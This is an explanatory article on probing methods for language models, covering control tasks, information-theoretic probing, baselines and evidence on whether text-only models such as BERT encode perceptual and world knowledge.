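# What probing shows about non-linguistic knowledge in pretrained language models

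## What is a probe, and what would non-linguistic knowledge be?

A language model is a neural network that computes how likely each word is to come next in a text or to fill a gap in it. BERT, T5 and GPT-2 are well-known examples. All three are text-only models, meaning their training data contained no images, sounds or actions. Probing is a method for finding out what information the numbers inside such a model carry. A researcher keeps the model fixed, records the numbers it computes while processing a text, and trains a second, much smaller model, the probe, to predict some property from them.

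In *Probing Classifiers*, a critical review, Belinkov (2021) traces probing to two 2015 studies of fixed word vectors, followed by work on translation systems and sentence encoders. Most of this early work tested for grammatical properties, such as part of speech or verb tense. But a probe can be trained to predict any label, so researchers can also test whether it can predict Lisbon's latitude from the numbers computed for the word "Lisbon".

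### From text to hidden states

Before a model processes a text, a program called a tokenizer splits it into tokens, which are common words or pieces of rarer ones. A large table assigns each token a vector, which is a list of numbers. In the smaller version of BERT, each vector has 768 numbers.

These vectors then pass through a stack of layers, twelve in that version of BERT, and each layer has two parts. Attention lets the vector at each token take in information from the vectors at other tokens. A small feed-forward network, or MLP (multi-layer perceptron), then transforms each token's vector separately. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, describes the process as additive: the vector after a layer equals the vector before it plus the contributions of attention and the MLP. After the last layer,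 the model converts the result into probabilities for words.

A hidden state is the vector at one token after one layer. The twelve-layer BERT produces 120 of them for a ten-token sentence, and a researcher must choose which to probe. Information about a chest might be at the word "chest", at the end of the sentence, or spread over all the tokens, and it might be in an early layer or a late one. Two studies of the same model can disagree because they probed different hidden states.

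A word's hidden state depends on its context, unlike the older static word embedding. Methods such as word2vec, GloVe and fastText learn one fixed vector per word from the words that occur near it, so "bank" has a single vector for both the institution and the riverside. BERT also starts with a single table entry for the word, but attention mixes in information from its neighbours, so its hidden state after "river" differs from its hidden state after "savings". BERT's attention covers both sides of a word, while a GPT-type model uses only the context to its left, so in "the bank of the river" its hidden state at "bank" cannot reflect "river".

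Static embeddings remain a useful baseline. If a probe can predict a property equally well from word2vec, simple statistics about neighbouring words are enough to supply it, and the rest of the model has added nothing. Static vectors cannot encode some properties, such as whether a chest in a story is full or empty, because the vector for "chest" is the same in both cases.

### What counts as non-linguistic

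In this research, knowledge is non-linguistic when it concerns the things words stand for rather than the way words combine. It includes perceptual relations (orange looks more like red than like blue), facts (Lisbon is the capital of Portugal), common sense (a dropped glass is likely to break), and entity states, which are the conditions of described things at a given point in a text.

Li, Nye and Andreas (2021), in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, give an example of an entity state. A text describes a room with a chest that holds only a key, and the next sentence is "You pick up the key". A grammatical analysis can identify the action, who did it, and what they picked up, but not the consequence that the chest is now empty. No sentence states this consequence, but it limits what can sensibly follow, since nobody can then take an apple out of the chest. Li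 and colleagues also distinguish such states from background knowledge. A model could have learned the capital of Portugal from thousands of documents, but it has to infer the contents of this chest from a new text.

Linguistic and non-linguistic knowledge are not sharply separated, since knowing what "empty" means is surely part of knowing English. But the distinction does show up in how models learn. Belinkov cites a finding by Zhang and colleagues that models need less training data to encode syntactic and semantic properties than to encode common-sense knowledge.

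### Why anyone would doubt it

People learn what orange looks like by looking at orange things, which a text-only model cannot do. Bender and Koller (2020) argue in *Climbing towards NLU* that no amount of text can make up for this. They define form as any observable realisation of language, such as marks on a page or bytes in a file. They define meaning as a relation between expressions and the communicative intents that people use them to evoke, and those intents are about something outside language. A language model's training data contain only form, so Bender and Koller conclude that the model cannot learn meaning from them.

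Their best-known illustration is an octopus that taps an undersea telegraph cable between two English speakers stranded on separate islands. The octopus knows no English but is very good at statistics, and it eventually predicts one speaker's replies well enough to cut the cable and impersonate him. It can keep up small talk, but when the other speaker is chased by a bear and asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, it can't give a useful answer. It may have noticed that "coconut" and "mango" appear in similar sentences, but it could not pick out a coconut from a row of objects.

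Bender and Koller also argue that a model trained on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub, but never shown a program running, would have no basis for working out what a program outputs. Colleagues objected that this code includes unit tests, which specify the expected output for a given input. Bender and Koller accept this, but reply that a learner able to recognise and interpret unit tests already has partial grounding, a link from symbols to what they stand for, in addition to the form.

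Li and colleagues call their work an empirical response to these arguments. They found that a linear probe could recover entity states, such as whether the chest is empty, from BART and T5, two text-only models. They claimed that in this "narrow sense" the models had learned meaning as well as form.

The two papers contradict each other less than they seem to. Bender and Koller grant that models pick up "some reflection of meaning", including which words are similar, and their conclusion follows almost directly from their definition. A probe cannot refute that conclusion, because the researcher who trains the probe supplies the missing side of the relation by taking labels from the world. But probing can test a broader claim that readers easily take from the argument, that a model trained on form has nothing inside it that corresponds to how the world is arranged. A map labeled in an unknown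 script still shows the cities in the right positions, and experiments are needed to find out whether text-only models contain anything similar.

### Three ways to test a model

**Training a probe.** The probing dataset pairs inputs with labels for the property of interest. The researcher runs each input through the frozen model, takes the hidden state at a chosen layer, fits the probe on some of the pairs and scores it on the rest. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) trained linear probes on image classifiers and compared them to thermometers, which measure the temperature in many places without affecting it. A linear probe multiplies each number in the hidden state by a weight, then sums the results and a constant. For a quantity such as latitude, that sum is the prediction. For categories, the probe computes one sum per category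 and turns the sums into probabilities.

In a small invented example, each hidden state has only two numbers, and a model computes (3, 1) for *red*, (2, 2) for *orange* and (−2, 1) for *blue*. The probe has to tell warm colours (target 1) from cool ones (target 0). Weights of 0.2 and 0.2 with a constant of 0.2 match the targets exactly: *red* comes to 0.6 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 1, *orange* to 0.4 + 0.4 + 0.2 = 1, and *blue* to −0.4 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.

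This perfect fit is worth nothing. With two weights and a constant to adjust, a probe can match any labels on these three words, including the nonsensical claim that red and blue are warm and orange is cool. The same thing happens at full size, where a linear probe on 768 numbers can typically fit any labels at all on up to 769 items. The evidence has to come from words that played no part in the fitting. If *yellow* turns out to be (1, 2.5) and *green* (−1, 1), the probe gives them 0.9 and 0.2, both on the correct side of one half, and now there is some reason to think that warmth has a direction in this space. (Control tasks, in which the same probe has to learn randomly reassigned labels, guard against the same danger.)

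A nonlinear probe has one or more layers of its own between the hidden state and the prediction. It can find patterns that no weighted sum would reveal, but it can also compute more of the property itself instead of reading it from the hidden state. Researchers disagree about which kind to prefer. According to Belinkov's summary, Pimentel and colleagues want the most complex probe available because it gives the best estimate of how much information the hidden state contains. Others prefer simple probes because a complex one may infer features the network never uses. The architecture gives this second view some support, since attention and the MLP both begin by taking weighted sums of the hidden state. The model's next layer can therefore extract in one step whatever a linear probe can read, although it may not use that information.

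**Comparing similarity tables.** Representational similarity analysis (RSA) comes from neuroscience and requires no training. The researcher computes the distance between the hidden states of every pair of items and puts the distances in a table. *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* describes this table as square and symmetric, with zeros on the diagonal. A second table records how much the same items differ according to another source, such as human judgement, and the researcher measures the correlation between the two tables. The advantage, as *Representational geometry* explains, is that nobody has to match the units in one system to those in the other, because the comparison involves only distances. Chrupała and Alishahi (2019), in *Correlating neural and symbolic representations of language*, used RSA to compare the vectors of neural models of language with syntax trees.

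For the three colours above, with human ratings that are also invented:

| Pair | Distance between hidden states | Difference as rated by people (0–10) |
|---|---|---|
| red, orange | 1.4 | 2 |
| red, blue | 5.0 | 9 |
| orange, blue | 4.1 | 8 |

The correlation between the columns is 0.99. Three pairs are far too few to draw a conclusion from, since a random ordering would match the human one one time in six, but a hundred colours would give 4,950 pairs.

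Unlike a probe, RSA counts every number in the hidden state, whether or not it is relevant. If each colour had a third number recording whether the word also names a fruit, say 9 for *orange* and 0 for the others, *red* and *blue* would become the closest pair and the correlation would drop to −0.48. The linear probe would be unaffected, because it can set the third weight to zero. A low RSA score may therefore mean only that colour is a small part of what the hidden states carry, but a high RSA score is harder to attribute to the method's flexibility than a high probe score is. The result can also depend on how distance is measured. The software toolbox *THINGSvision* offers several measures, including Euclidean, correlation and cosine distance, and they need not agree.

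Researchers can test a model directly with a cloze prompt, which is a sentence with a gap, such as "The capital of Portugal is ___" or "The colour most similar to red is ___". They check which word the model ranks highest, or whether it ranks the right word above a wrong one. This method needs no second model, and a correct answer shows that the information reaches the output. But a model may fail on one phrasing and succeed on another, or succeed because the exact sentence was in its training data. There is also no natural cloze prompt for a colour's position in a three-dimensional space. Bender and Koller object to how such tests have been described. They quote a 2019 paper by Petroni and colleagues on models' ability to "recall factual knowledge", and call this a gross overclaim if it means recall as humans do it.

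### Decodable, encoded, used

Belinkov complains that researchers describe successful probes with words such as quality, readability and usability, often without defining them. Three claims need keeping apart.

A property is *decodable* from a hidden state if some probe can predict it from that state. This is a weak claim because the knowledge could be in the probe rather than the model. For example, the hidden state for "Lisbon" identifies the word, so a sufficiently flexible probe could learn which latitude goes with which word.

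A property is *encoded* if the model has made it easier to read than it was in the input or in a simple baseline. Li and colleagues apply a standard of this kind when they require that control tasks or baseline models cannot account for a probe's accuracy. Barez and colleagues use the word more loosely, calling a property encoded whenever the information is present. Alain and Bengio showed why ease of reading should be distinguished from presence. A network cannot add information about an image as it passes the image from layer to layer. Yet in ResNet-50, an image classifier, the error rate of linear probes fell from 99 per cent on the raw input to 31 per cent after the last block of layers, because the network had rearranged the information into a form that a weighted sum could pick up. They compare a photograph of a lion with a printout of its computer file, which contains more information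 but would not let a person recognise the lion in time to run.

A property is *used* if changing it in the hidden state changes the model's output as predicted. No probe score can show this; it takes an intervention, which is an edit to the hidden state while the model is running. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, imagine someone throwing block letters that spell a word into a pond. An observer with good enough instruments might work out the word from the ripples, even though the pond doesn't use that information.

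In an experiment that Belinkov describes, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy built training sets in which every example had the same value for some linguistic property. For example, every sentence might be in the past tense. Because the property never varied, it could not help a model with its task, yet probes still learned to predict it from the trained models' hidden states. It is harder to rule out that a property is useful to a language model, since almost any feature of a text, or of the world it describes, might help to predict some later word. One can therefore always argue that the model must be using colour or location because the information would be useful to it, but that argument always needs checking.

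## Is the knowledge in the model or in the probe?

A high probe score may mean that the model has made the property easy to read, but there are other possible explanations. The probe may have memorised each word's label. The network's layers may blend each word with its neighbours without having learned anything about either. Or the wording of the text may reveal the answer, in which case a program that counts words would do as well. Researchers have a control for each of these alternatives. They developed most of the controls on grammatical properties, which have large labelled datasets, and some must be adapted for non-linguistic properties, such as those of colours, cities or chests.

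### Control tasks and selectivity

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) tested probes on part-of-speech tagging, which means assigning each word one of 45 tags, such as plural noun or past-tense verb. The probes took hidden states from ELMo, a text-only model slightly older than BERT, as input.

The control task assigns each word in the vocabulary a random tag, which stays the same in every context. "Dog" might be tagged as an adverb throughout the corpus. Because the tags are consistent, a probe can learn them, but they reflect nothing about English, so it must recognise each word and memorise its tag. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real tags minus the accuracy on the random ones, so a linear probe that scores 97.2 and 71.2 has a selectivity of 26.0.

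| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

These probes are almost equally accurate on the real tags. But the probe with 1,000 hidden units can also learn almost any arbitrary labels, so its 97.3% accuracy is poor evidence about what ELMo encodes. Shrinking the hidden layer to ten units lowered accuracy by only a tenth of a point and made the probe far more selective. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the probe during training and was then the usual way to constrain a probe, did not reliably improve selectivity.

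Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. The linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer than on its first (96.6 against 97.2) but more selective (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that a probe can identify the word more easily from the first layer, and a word's identity is a strong predictor of its part-of-speech tag. If so, the first layer's higher accuracy is weak evidence that it represents grammar better.

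Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) criticise this method in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*. They point out that a lookup table is the best possible solution to a control task, so choosing probes by selectivity means choosing ones that are bad at memorising. They see no reason to penalise memorising words, which is part of knowing a language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that only the probe can learn random labels. Its method, which obtains the tag by prompting the language model, scored 74.48 per cent on a control task, only 19.80 points below its score on real tags. That gap gave it the lowest selectivity of the methods compared, although the paper's other tests had ranked it as the most selective.

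For properties such as latitude, a control task can be uninformative. A city has one latitude wherever its name appears, and a careful researcher tests the probe on cities absent from the probe's training data. No probe can predict random latitudes for unseen cities, so the control score is at chance and selectivity adds nothing to the ordinary test score. Control tasks are useful when the same words appear in both the training and test data, as "chest" and "key" do in stories about rooms.

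The random labels should follow whatever shortcut the probe might take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether a hidden state from a written-out chain of reasoning would recover the right answer when patched into another run. Earlier states recovered it more often than later ones, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. One control therefore gave all states at a position the same random label. Another shuffled the real labels among states at the same position, and the real probes beat it by an average of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B. (The scale is AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one; 0.5 is guessing.)

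### Why a hidden state cannot contain more than the text

Pimentel and colleagues also reject the choice between a model that encodes a property and a probe that learned it. They treat probing as an estimate of mutual information, the number of bits by which a hidden state reduces uncertainty about a label:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

The information that a hidden state R carries about a label T is H(T) − H(T | R), where H(T) is the average uncertainty about the label beforehand and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains once the hidden state is known. Nobody can compute H(T | R) directly, but any probe's cross-entropy is an upper bound on it. Cross-entropy is the average of −log₂ p, where p is the probability the probe gave to the correct label. For English part-of-speech tags, H(T) was 3.61 bits and the best probe on a multilingual BERT had a cross-entropy of 0.23 bits, so the hidden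 states carried at least 3.38 bits about the tags. A better probe can only tighten this bound, so this approach favors complex probes.

The data-processing inequality then causes trouble. It is a theorem of information theory: no computation on a signal can add information about something else. BERT computes its hidden states from the sentence S and nothing else, so

I(T; S) ≥ I(T; BERT(S))

Pimentel and colleagues consider it a mild assumption that BERT never gives two different sentences the same vectors. If that is true, someone could in principle reconstruct each sentence from its vectors, so no information is lost, and BERT's hidden states contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does. A perfect probe would then reveal facts about English and none about BERT.

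In terms of mutual information, the name "Lisbon" already has all the information about the city's latitude, even though a model surely brings something to the word that its six letters lack. This is because mutual information places no limit on the work a reader may do, and a reader with a gazetteer can turn the name into a latitude. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) makes the same point with an encrypted document, which has exactly as much information about its topic as the plain version, although someone without the key would need an enormous amount of work to extract it. The paper concludes that estimating mutual information is the wrong goal for probing.

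Pimentel and colleagues grant that BERT may make information easier to extract, and they ask for a rigorous measure of ease. "Encoded" therefore has to mean "easier to extract", and a claim that a model encodes something is incomplete without the kind of probe and the amount of data.

### Measuring how easy a property is to read

**Description length.** Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure ease as the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the hidden states. In their online version, Alice has the hidden states and the labels, Bob has only the hidden states, and both agree in advance how to train a probe. Alice sends a first batch of labels without compression. Both then train the same probe on that batch, and Alice uses its predictions to compress the next one, because a label to which the probe gives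 probability p costs only −log₂ p bits. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue. The total is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(labels in batch i+1 | their hidden states)

where K is the number of possible labels, t₁ is the size of the first batch, and pᵢ is the probe trained on the first i batches.

Suppose we encode 1,000 labels of two kinds, using one bit for each of the first 100. If a probe trained on those 100 gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 for each remaining label, the other 900 take 0.152 bits each and the total is 237 bits. If another probe reaches only 0.6 after 100 labels and needs 500 to reach 0.9, its total is 100 + 295 + 76 = 471 bits. Both probes end up equally accurate, but the second total is larger because the labels were harder for that probe to learn.

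A variational version of the code includes the probe, so a more complicated probe makes the code longer. The variational and online versions agreed closely in Voita and Titov's experiments, which used Hewitt and Liang's data. On ELMo's context-free word vectors, a probe was 96.3 per cent accurate on random tags and 93.7 per cent on real ones, so its selectivity was negative. The online code was still shorter for the real tags, at 173 kilobits against 302 for the random ones. Across ten probe settings on these vectors, accuracy was higher for the random tags in eight, but description length was shorter for the real tags in all ten.

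A researcher can also train a series of probes, from very simple to very flexible, and plot the accuracy of each. According to Hewitt and colleagues, Pimentel and others argued for this approach in a second paper of 2020. Hewitt and Liang's results give different curves for two tasks. For part-of-speech tags, a linear probe restricted to ten dimensions scored 97.0, an ordinary linear probe 97.2, and larger networks 97.3. This curve is almost flat, so the property is available even to the simplest probe. For finding the word on which each word grammatically depends, the simplest probe scored 89.0, a network with one hidden layer 92.3, and one with two layers 93.9. This rise is ambiguous, because the larger probes may be learning some of the grammar themselves.

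**Conditional probing.** Many studies train one probe on hidden states and another on a baseline, such as static word embeddings, and subtract the scores. Hewitt and colleagues show that this subtraction can mislead. Suppose 90 of 100 test words have only one possible tag, and the tags of the other 10 depend on context. A probe on static vectors gets the 90 right and guesses half of the 10, for a total of 95. If a hidden state carries information only about the 10 ambiguous words, a probe on it gets those right and perhaps 20 of the others by chance, for a total of 30. The difference is −65, which makes the hidden state look worthless even though it carries the information that the static vectors lack.

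Their remedy is to give the baseline to both probes:

score on [baseline; hidden state] − score on [baseline; zeros]

In the example, the first probe gets 100 and the second 95, so the hidden state contributes 5. When the score is a log-probability, the result estimates what the paper calls conditional V-information, where V is the family of probes allowed, for instance all linear ones. The ordinary version is

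I_V(R → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | R)

where Y is the label and H_V(Y | R) is the lowest average of −log p that any probe in V can reach from R. If V contains every possible function, this is mutual information again. If V is restricted, a network can create usable information by rearranging its input, which is just what the encrypted document lacks.

On ELMo, the usual subtraction gave the first layer 0.20 bits of part-of-speech information beyond the word vectors and the second layer 0.16. Conditional probing gave 0.22 and 0.20, so half of the apparent decline disappeared. In RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, part-of-speech information seemed to fade in the later layers. The information already available from the input vectors did fade, but the information that depended on context persisted much deeper.

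### Which baseline rules out what

| Baseline | Rival explanation it tests | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Random labels | The probe memorised a label for each word | The network may have learned nothing relevant |
| Randomly initialised network | Architecture and a trained probe are enough | Simple word statistics may be enough |
| Static word embeddings | Statistics about neighbouring words are enough | Phrasing or spelling may reveal the label |
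| Surface features of the text | Spelling, word choice or length reveals the label | The probe may follow some related property |

Probes can score well even on untrained networks. Voita and Titov kept ELMo's trained word vectors and replaced all the weights above them with random ones. A probe on the word vectors alone tagged 91.3 per cent of words correctly, and a probe on the first random layer tagged 95.7 per cent. Random weights still mix information from neighbouring words into each word's representation, and the probe learns to use it. A probe on the trained first layer scored 97.8 per cent, so only 2.1 points are due to what ELMo learned above its word vectors. The gap in description length was wider, with 192 kilobits for the trained layer and 294 for the random one.

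Random labels would not have exposed this problem, because a probe on an untrained network is much more accurate on the real labels than on random ones. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe had a selectivity (the difference between those two accuracies) of 20.6 points on a randomly initialised network. Static embeddings such as word2vec and GloVe test something different, because they are themselves learned from text. If a model only matches them, this is evidence against its layers adding the knowledge, but not against text as the source.

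Surface features matter most when the two classes of examples come from different sources. *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) discusses probes meant to detect whether a model saw a text during training. One such probe reached an AUROC of 69.8 (50 is chance) on a benchmark whose seen texts are older than its unseen ones. Other researchers had shown that a classifier with no access to the model could also separate those two sets, using topic and style. On a fairer test, with both sets drawn from the same dataset, the probe scored 54.0 and 51.9.

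### Floors, ceilings and headroom

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, turns the surface baseline into a scale. The score in question is R², the share of the variation in a quantity that a probe can predict. The floor is the R² attainable from simple inputs that the researcher names in advance, the ceiling is the R² attainable from the whole input, and the gap between them is the headroom. The normalised score is the fraction of the headroom that the probe recovers:

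U = (R² of the probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Garg tested this on small transformers trained to combine the results of several studies into one estimate. To weight the studies correctly, the model has to infer how much their true effects differ, which the input never states. With familiar data, the largest model's probe reached an R² of 0.64 for the total weight. With data in which each study was noisier, it fell to 0.40. The data had become less informative, but the hidden states were about as good as before. The floor had risen from 0.01 to 0.09 and the ceiling had fallen from 0.82 to 0.47, so the recovered share was (0.64 − 0.01) / (0.82 − 0.01) = 0.78 before the change and (0.40 − 0.09) / (0.47 − 0.09) = 0.82 after it. Conditional probing alone would not have shown this, because the gain over the baseline fell from 0.58 to 0.31.

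The paper then computes floors for four well-known probing studies of language models. In one, on geography, letter sequences in place names alone predict world coordinates with an R² of 0.61. Another study used probes to predict a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from a chatbot's hidden states. The probes scored 94 to 98 per cent, but a classifier that counted word sequences in the conversation scored 92 to 98. The conversations were role-played to reveal the attribute, so the probes' high scores don't show what the model knows about the user.

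Probes for whether a statement is true did better than a classifier that uses only word sequences, at least when tested on new kinds of statement. The word-sequence classifier was 97 to 99 per cent accurate on sentences about which of two numbers is larger. When it was trained on those sentences and tested on Spanish–English translations, its accuracy fell to 49 per cent, while the published probes reached 97. The wording patterns it learned from one topic didn't help with the other, so the probes must have used something other than wording.

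These last results are less firm than those on small transformers, where Garg could calculate the floor and ceiling exactly. For language models the ceiling is mostly unknown, and the paper sets it to 1. Any floor also depends on which simple inputs the researcher thought of, and a richer set of inputs might raise it.

### Probes that follow a nuisance variable

A probe can beat all of these baselines and still measure the wrong thing. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (Klein, 2026) defines a nuisance as an attribute that is distinct from the target but may be correlated with it. Suppose the target T and the nuisance N are each 0 or 1, and a probe's score is T + 0.5N. Every example with T = 1 scores at least 1, and every example with T = 0 scores at most 0.5, so the probe has a perfect AUROC even though its score changes whenever N does.

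To see how often this happens, Klein trained many linear probes on two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, with four pairs of target and nuisance. In one pair, the target was whether a restaurant review praised the service and the nuisance was whether it praised the food. The two agreed in 90 per cent of the training examples. Klein then took pairs of reviews that differed only in their opinion of the food and measured how far the "service" score moved, as a fraction of the average gap in score between good-service and bad-service reviews. A value of 0 means no net effect, and 1 means changing the opinion of the food moved the score as much as changing the opinion of the service.

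Among the Qwen probes that were statistically as accurate as the best one, nuisance sensitivity ranged from 0.54 to 0.83. When the target was surgeon or nurse and the nuisance was the person's gender, it ranged from 0.09 to 0.42 across 65 equally accurate probes. Accuracy did not reliably predict which probes were less sensitive, since its rank correlation with sensitivity ranged from −0.61 to +0.38 depending on the setting. All the accurate probes had low sensitivity in only one pair, where the target was negative reviews and the nuisance was words like "not".

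Most of the effect came from the probes' training data. When target and nuisance agreed in only half of the examples, the average shift mostly disappeared, although some of it remained for the restaurant reviews. Choosing a probe by its accuracy on examples where target and nuisance disagree also helped. On the restaurant reviews, this lowered the value for Qwen from 0.69 to 0.54 and lowered AUROC by 0.012. Removing the nuisance directions from the hidden states before training lowered the value to 0.34. The evidence is limited because the two language models that judged which edits had changed only the nuisance often disagreed, and they accepted just 41 per cent of the restaurant edits. Klein also tested only probes for properties of the text itself, but the argument applies to knowledge of the world too, where correlated properties are common. A probe for a city's latitude may partly follow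 its climate, and a random split into training and test cities would not reveal this, because latitude and climate are correlated in both sets.

### Why a failed probe is weak evidence of absence

The data-processing argument also limits what a low score can show. If BERT's hidden states preserve the whole sentence, a probe's failure cannot show that they lack information the sentence contains. Braun, summarising Belinkov's survey, writes that a negative result shows only that the property is not linearly decodable where the researcher looked.

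A probe may miss information that the model contains because the probe is too simple or had too little data. In the grammatical-dependency task, networks with hidden layers beat the simplest probe by several points. Pimentel and colleagues found that BERT appeared to carry less part-of-speech information than fastText in six of eleven languages. In theory this cannot happen, because BERT's hidden state identifies the word and the word determines its fastText vector. The probes had failed to learn the connection from a finite dataset.

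A probe can also miss information that a model has if the probe's labels express it in a different form. Othello-GPT is a small transformer trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello, in which discs change colour when a player surrounds them. A linear probe for whether each square was black, white or empty reached an accuracy of only 0.74, below the floor of 0.80 that Garg computed from who had placed each disc, ignoring later changes of colour. When other researchers relabelled the squares as "mine", "theirs" or "empty" from the point of view of the player to move, a linear probe reached 0.99, against a floor of 0.81. The model had organised the board around whose turn it was, which the first set of labels did not reflect.

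A probe can also fail because noise in the data limits the highest possible score, as happened with Garg's noisier data, where even a perfect probe could not have scored above 0.47. A failure is therefore stronger evidence when a researcher has shown that the property can be detected, for example by using the same probe and the same amount of data to read it from another layer or another model.

Information is certain to be absent from a representation only when the architecture rules it out. For example, a static word vector cannot encode a property that varies with the word's context, and a model that uses only earlier words cannot encode a property that depends on later ones.

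## Do text-only models encode which things look alike?

A sleeping dog and a running dog look different, and BERT's hidden states for "dog" could reflect that because, unlike a static embedding, they vary with context. Ilharco, Zellers and colleagues (2020) tested this with photographs in *Probing Contextual Language Models for Common Ground with Visual Representations*. They trained a probe to use the hidden state of a noun in a caption to predict what the pictured object looks like. Given "cat" in a caption, the probe should find a picture of a cat, ideally the cat the caption describes.

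### From a noun to an image patch

The captions and photographs came mostly from MS-COCO, a dataset of 120,000 images with about five captions each. An object detector, Faster R-CNN, found the objects in each image, gave each one of 1,600 labels, and computed 2,048 numbers describing its patch of the image. When a label also appeared in one of the image's captions, the researchers paired the word's last-layer hidden state with the patch's numbers. A photo captioned "a white cat asleep on a sofa" could supply one pair for the cat and another for the sofa.

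The probe was a small LSTM, a network that processes a sequence one vector at a time. It needed to handle sequences because a name like "fire extinguisher" takes up several tokens. A linear layer turned the LSTM's output into 2,048 predicted image features. The language model and the detector stayed frozen.

Ilharco and colleagues trained the probe with a loss called InfoNCE, which turns each noun into a multiple-choice question:

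L = −log [ exp(v̂ · v) / Σ exp(v̂ · v′) ]

Here v̂ is the probe's prediction and v is the patch that goes with the noun. The sum runs over v and a set of wrong patches, and the loss is averaged over all nouns. The dot product v̂ · v multiplies the two lists number by number and adds the products, so a larger value means a better match. The fraction is the probability that the probe gives to the right patch. If the dot products are 3 for the right patch and 1 and 0 for two wrong ones, the exponentials are 20.1, 2.7 and 1.0. The right patch then has probability 20.1/23.8 = 0.84, and the loss is 0.17. In training, each noun had 3,071 wrong patches, and a probe guessing at random would have had a loss of about 8.

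The researchers kept 200 of the 1,600 categories out of the probe's training data, and repeated the procedure with five random splits. The test set held 1,000 pairs from these unseen categories, and the probe ranked the patches for each noun. Category recall is the share of nouns for which the top patch shows the right kind of object, and instance recall is the share for which it is the exact patch. In the control task, the researchers consistently swapped the categories, so that "cat" went with pictures of dogs and "dog" with pictures of trees.

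| Input to the probe | Right category first (%) | Right patch first (%) | Right patch in top five (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 6.0 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Control (swapped categories) | 3.0 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| GloVe | 87.3 | 5.1 | 18.5 |
| BERT base | 88.1 | 12.0 | 36.0 |
| RoBERTa base | 90.4 | 11.6 | 34.4 |
| T5 large | 87.2 | 11.8 | 34.7 |
| ViLBERT-MT (also trained on images) | 90.8 | 15.4 | 42.4 |

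The control probe reached 41.3 per cent category recall on familiar categories, because it could memorise some of the swaps, but only 3.0 per cent on unseen ones. A probe that has never been trained on kites can find a kite only if the word "kite" relates to other words in roughly the same way as pictures of kites relate to other pictures.

The choice of loss also affected the probe's accuracy. With the same BERT hidden states, a probe trained to minimise squared error found the right category only 57.5 per cent of the time. If Ilharco and colleagues had used only this probe, BERT would have looked much less informative than it is.

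In a smaller test, people saw a noun in its caption and picked the best match from 100 image patches. They were right 76 per cent of the time, compared with 53 per cent for ViLBERT-MT and 43 per cent for BERT. Since people missed about a quarter, some captions evidently don't single out one patch. Training on images as well as text raised accuracy by ten points, but it was still 23 points below that of people.

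### What word statistics already supply

The most informative comparison in the table is with GloVe, whose vectors ignore context. Its category recall is within a point of BERT's, and scores varied by two to four points between splits, so the difference is not meaningful. A probe can decode which kinds of things look alike from BERT, but no more easily than from simple co-occurrence statistics. This test therefore gives no evidence that BERT's layers encode visual similarity between categories in the stricter sense of "encoded".

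For instances, however, BERT more than doubles GloVe's score because it uses context. BERT's instance recall dropped as the researchers masked more of the caption, and it was slightly worse than GloVe's when only the noun was left. Recall was also higher for nouns modified by an adjective such as "white" or "big".

This shows that BERT mixes "white" into the hidden state of "cat". It is less clear whether BERT has any information about what white things look like, because the probe may have learned that itself. The split kept 200 nouns out of training but no colours or sizes, so the probe could learn from hundreds of thousands of captions which image features go with "white". The category result is therefore better evidence about what text alone provides, even though only the instance result favours BERT.

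### Labels inside the image features

The image features reflect how English speakers sort objects as well as how the objects look, so a text-only model may match them partly because of that sorting. Ilharco and colleagues don't raise this problem in their main text. Faster R-CNN was trained on photographs in which people had named the objects, including objects from the 200 categories that were new to the probe. That training had already made the features of different kites similar to each other and distinct from those of everything else. The detector's labels also determined which answers were correct, since a patch counted as a kite if the detector labeled it one.

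Training on labels probably can't explain the whole result. A detector learns from labels that kites, parachutes and cows are different categories, but not that kites look more like parachutes than cows. The probe also had to find the right region for a category it had never been trained on. But the tidy clusters that label training produces surely contributed to the 88 per cent score. The obvious check is to use an image network trained without labels.

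Merullo, Castricato and colleagues (2022), in *Linearly Mapping from Image to Text Space*, made that comparison while mapping in the opposite direction, from images to text. They trained only a linear map between a frozen image encoder (a network that turns an image into vectors) and GPT-J, a frozen text-only model with six billion parameters. The map converts the encoder's output into vectors of the size that GPT-J uses for its tokens. GPT-J receives these vectors, followed by the words "A picture of", and writes a caption. This is a stricter test than a probe, because the language model has to use the information to write the caption.

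The encoders differed in how much language their training involved. BEIT learned, without labels, to predict hidden parts of images. NF-ResNet50 learned to sort images into named classes, and CLIP learned to match images with captions. On 37,000 photographs of 50 kinds of animal, GPT-J's caption named the right animal 59 per cent of the time with CLIP, 43 per cent with NF-ResNet50, 13 per cent with BEIT and 0.4 per cent with an untrained encoder.

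Labels clearly help a great deal. Architecture isn't the explanation, because further training BEIT itself to classify images raised its score on one captioning benchmark from 18.9 to 45.3, slightly above CLIP's 43.9. (The score, CIDEr-D, rewards words that people also used for the same image.)

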